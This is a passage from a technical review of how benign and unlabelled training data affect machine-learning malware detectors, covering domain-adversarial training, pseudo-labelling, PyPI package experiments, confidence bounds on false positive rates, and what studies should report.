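Domain-adversarial training, a related method for neural networks, is designed to learn features that are useful for the task but do not vary with the source, as *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) explains. During training, a second network learns to predict each file's source from the features, and the first network adjusts the features to make that prediction fail. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues tried this on detectors trained on EMBER and tested on UCSB-Packed, a dataset with many packed files. Training on EMBER instead of UCSB-Packed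 lowered the F1 score by 26.1 points on average, and the adversarial method recovered 14.7 of those points.

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that when features must work in every source, the set of acceptable features shrinks with each source added, so training may discard information that is valid in only some sources. Kaya and colleagues suspected that their own training penalty had this effect when they made it too strong.

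All these methods also need both classes from each source. In the usual dataset, every benign file comes from Windows and every malicious one from a malware collection, so a file's source determines its label. Any feature that separates malware from benign files then also separates the sources, and a strict penalty would remove the useful features along with the spurious ones.

### Learning from unlabelled files

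Files from endpoints are plentiful, but few have reliable labels. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues use the detector itself to label the rest. A network first converts each file into a point, with similar files close together. In the simpler of their two methods, an unlabelled file gets the label of the nearer class centre. The other method trains one classifier on the labelled files, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and trains a second classifier on those provisional labels. It then tests the second classifier on the original files, whose true labels are known, and uses the errors to improve the network. Both methods add only the files labelled with the most confidence to the final training set.

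A detector trained on EMBER had an F1 score of 0.725 on UCSB-Packed. The two methods raised it to 0.916 and 0.938, close to the 0.986 of a detector trained on labelled UCSB-Packed files. These gains are large, but the methods learned from unlabelled files in the same dataset as the test files. In an Android experiment where some test files resembled neither the labelled nor the unlabelled ones, the better method recovered 12.4 of the 22.7 lost points. The F1 scores also do not show whether false alarms or missed malware fell more.

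In *Where we're going, we don't need (negative) labels*, Elkind trains a malware detector without benign labels, partly because the available ones often cover only trivial cases such as Microsoft software. The method first treats every unlabelled file as benign. It then estimates what share of these files is malware, removes that share, starting with the highest malware scores, and trains again on the rest. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling.

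Elkind tested the method on EMBER by hiding between 5% and 55% of the malware among the benign files. Compared with calling all the unlabelled files benign, the method significantly reduced the error rate at five of the eleven levels, including every level from 40% up. The difference was not significant in a further test that added the 300,000 files Anderson and Roth had published without labels. Elkind suspects that the method sometimes mistakenly removes unusual benign files, the ones a better benign set most needs, so the detector never learns about them.

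Both approaches face a further difficulty on endpoints, where malware is rare, whereas about two thirds of the files in UCSB-Packed are malicious. If a detector labels 100,000 benign files and 10 malicious ones, and gets 1% of the benign files wrong, it adds 1,000 false examples of malware to at most 10 real ones. Training on them would reinforce its false alarms. Labeling all the files benign would introduce only 10 wrong labels. That may be the better choice for ordinary endpoint files, if someone checks the highest-scoring ones, but it is riskier late in the series of checks, where malware is more common.

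### What live packages added on PyPI

Montaruli and colleagues tested how more realistic training data affects their detector of malicious Python packages. They first trained it on MalwareBench, a 2023 research dataset with 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. The detector caught 95% of the malware in that dataset at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 68% of the malware in packages newly uploaded to PyPI.

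They then added packages they had collected from PyPI over 80 days in late 2024 and tested the detector on the 37 days of uploads described earlier, which date from spring 2025 and include 216 malicious releases. The researchers had also trained the second detector in the table on malware they had disguised.

| Detector | Training data | False alarms | Malware caught | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
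| Standard | MalwareBench | 798 | 147 | 31.9% |
| Standard | MalwareBench and live packages | 786 | 167 | 22.7% |
| With disguised malware | MalwareBench | 792 | 153 | 29.2% |
| With disguised malware | MalwareBench and live packages | 781 | 180 | 16.7% |

Both detectors missed considerably less malware and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Changing the training data can thus lower the FNR at a fixed FPR, and a better benign set should do the same.

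It is less certain how much of the gain came from benign packages. To keep undetected malware out of the training data, the researchers added only packages with a popularity score of at least 8, which suggests that most additions were benign. But the live packages were also newer than MalwareBench, and the study did not test the effect of age separately. The popularity filter excluded up to half of the benign packages, including many obscure ones that might be difficult for a detector to classify, so a wider selection might have helped more. Malicious packages also tend to arrive in campaigns with nearly identical code, so the 27 additional detections in the last row may represent far fewer independent successes.

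### How many benign files a test needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A test on 1,000 files with no false alarms therefore shows only that the FPR is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean 300 false alarms a day if the detector scans 100,000 benign files daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 files with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

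Suppose a detector raises 17 false alarms on 16,611 benign files, the size of the Chocolatey set. The measured false positive rate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.16%. At 100,000 files a day, that range means about 60 to 160 false alarms daily.

This calculation treats every file as independent, which files from one installer are not. They often share a compiler, a signature and libraries, so a detector that flags one of them is more likely to flag the others. If all 17 false alarms came from a single product, they would be closer to one observation than to 17. Statisticians allow for such groups by dividing the number of files by:

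1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of files per installer and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two files from the same installer. With ten files per installer and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 16,611 files count as about 5,900 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.04% to 0.22%. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole installers at random, instead of single files, and recalculating the FPR each time.

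### What a study should report

*White is the New Black*, a 2015 ShmooCon talk, presented a method for collecting benign files and argued that they need the same level of confidence as malicious ones. In 2017, Brandon and Seymour proposed a standard for benign datasets. They pointed out that researchers often cannot release their data, which leaves the field without common benchmarks and makes it hard to study how detectors perform across datasets. The standard does not seem to have become common practice, because the large datasets published since then each follow their own rules.

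Even a study that cannot publish its benign files can describe them well enough for readers to judge the result. It should report:

- **Sources and dates.** Readers need to know where the benign and malicious files came from, when they first appeared, and which files the researchers excluded. Dates also show whether the test files are newer than the training files, a condition that the Tesseract software described by McFadden (2024) enforces automatically.
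- **The share of operating-system files.** This should be a percentage for the training set and for the test set, because "collected from Windows computers" can mean anything from a fresh installation to a developer's machine.
- **The FPR for each source, with the number of files.** Suppose the FPR is 0.02% on Windows files, 0.1% on third-party applications and 2% on developer tools. If these make up 80%, 19% and 1% of the test set, the overall FPR is 0.055%. A company where the shares are 20%, 60% and 20% can work out from the separate rates that its own FPR would be about 0.46%, more than eight times as high.
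- **Where the threshold was set.** The study should name the files used to choose it and say whether it stayed the same in every test.
- **The FNR at that threshold on other data.** The malware should come from a collection that played no part in training or in the choice of threshold, and the study should give the FPR on outside benign files at the same setting. If the researchers then reset the threshold to bring false alarms back within the budget, they should report the new FNR as well.
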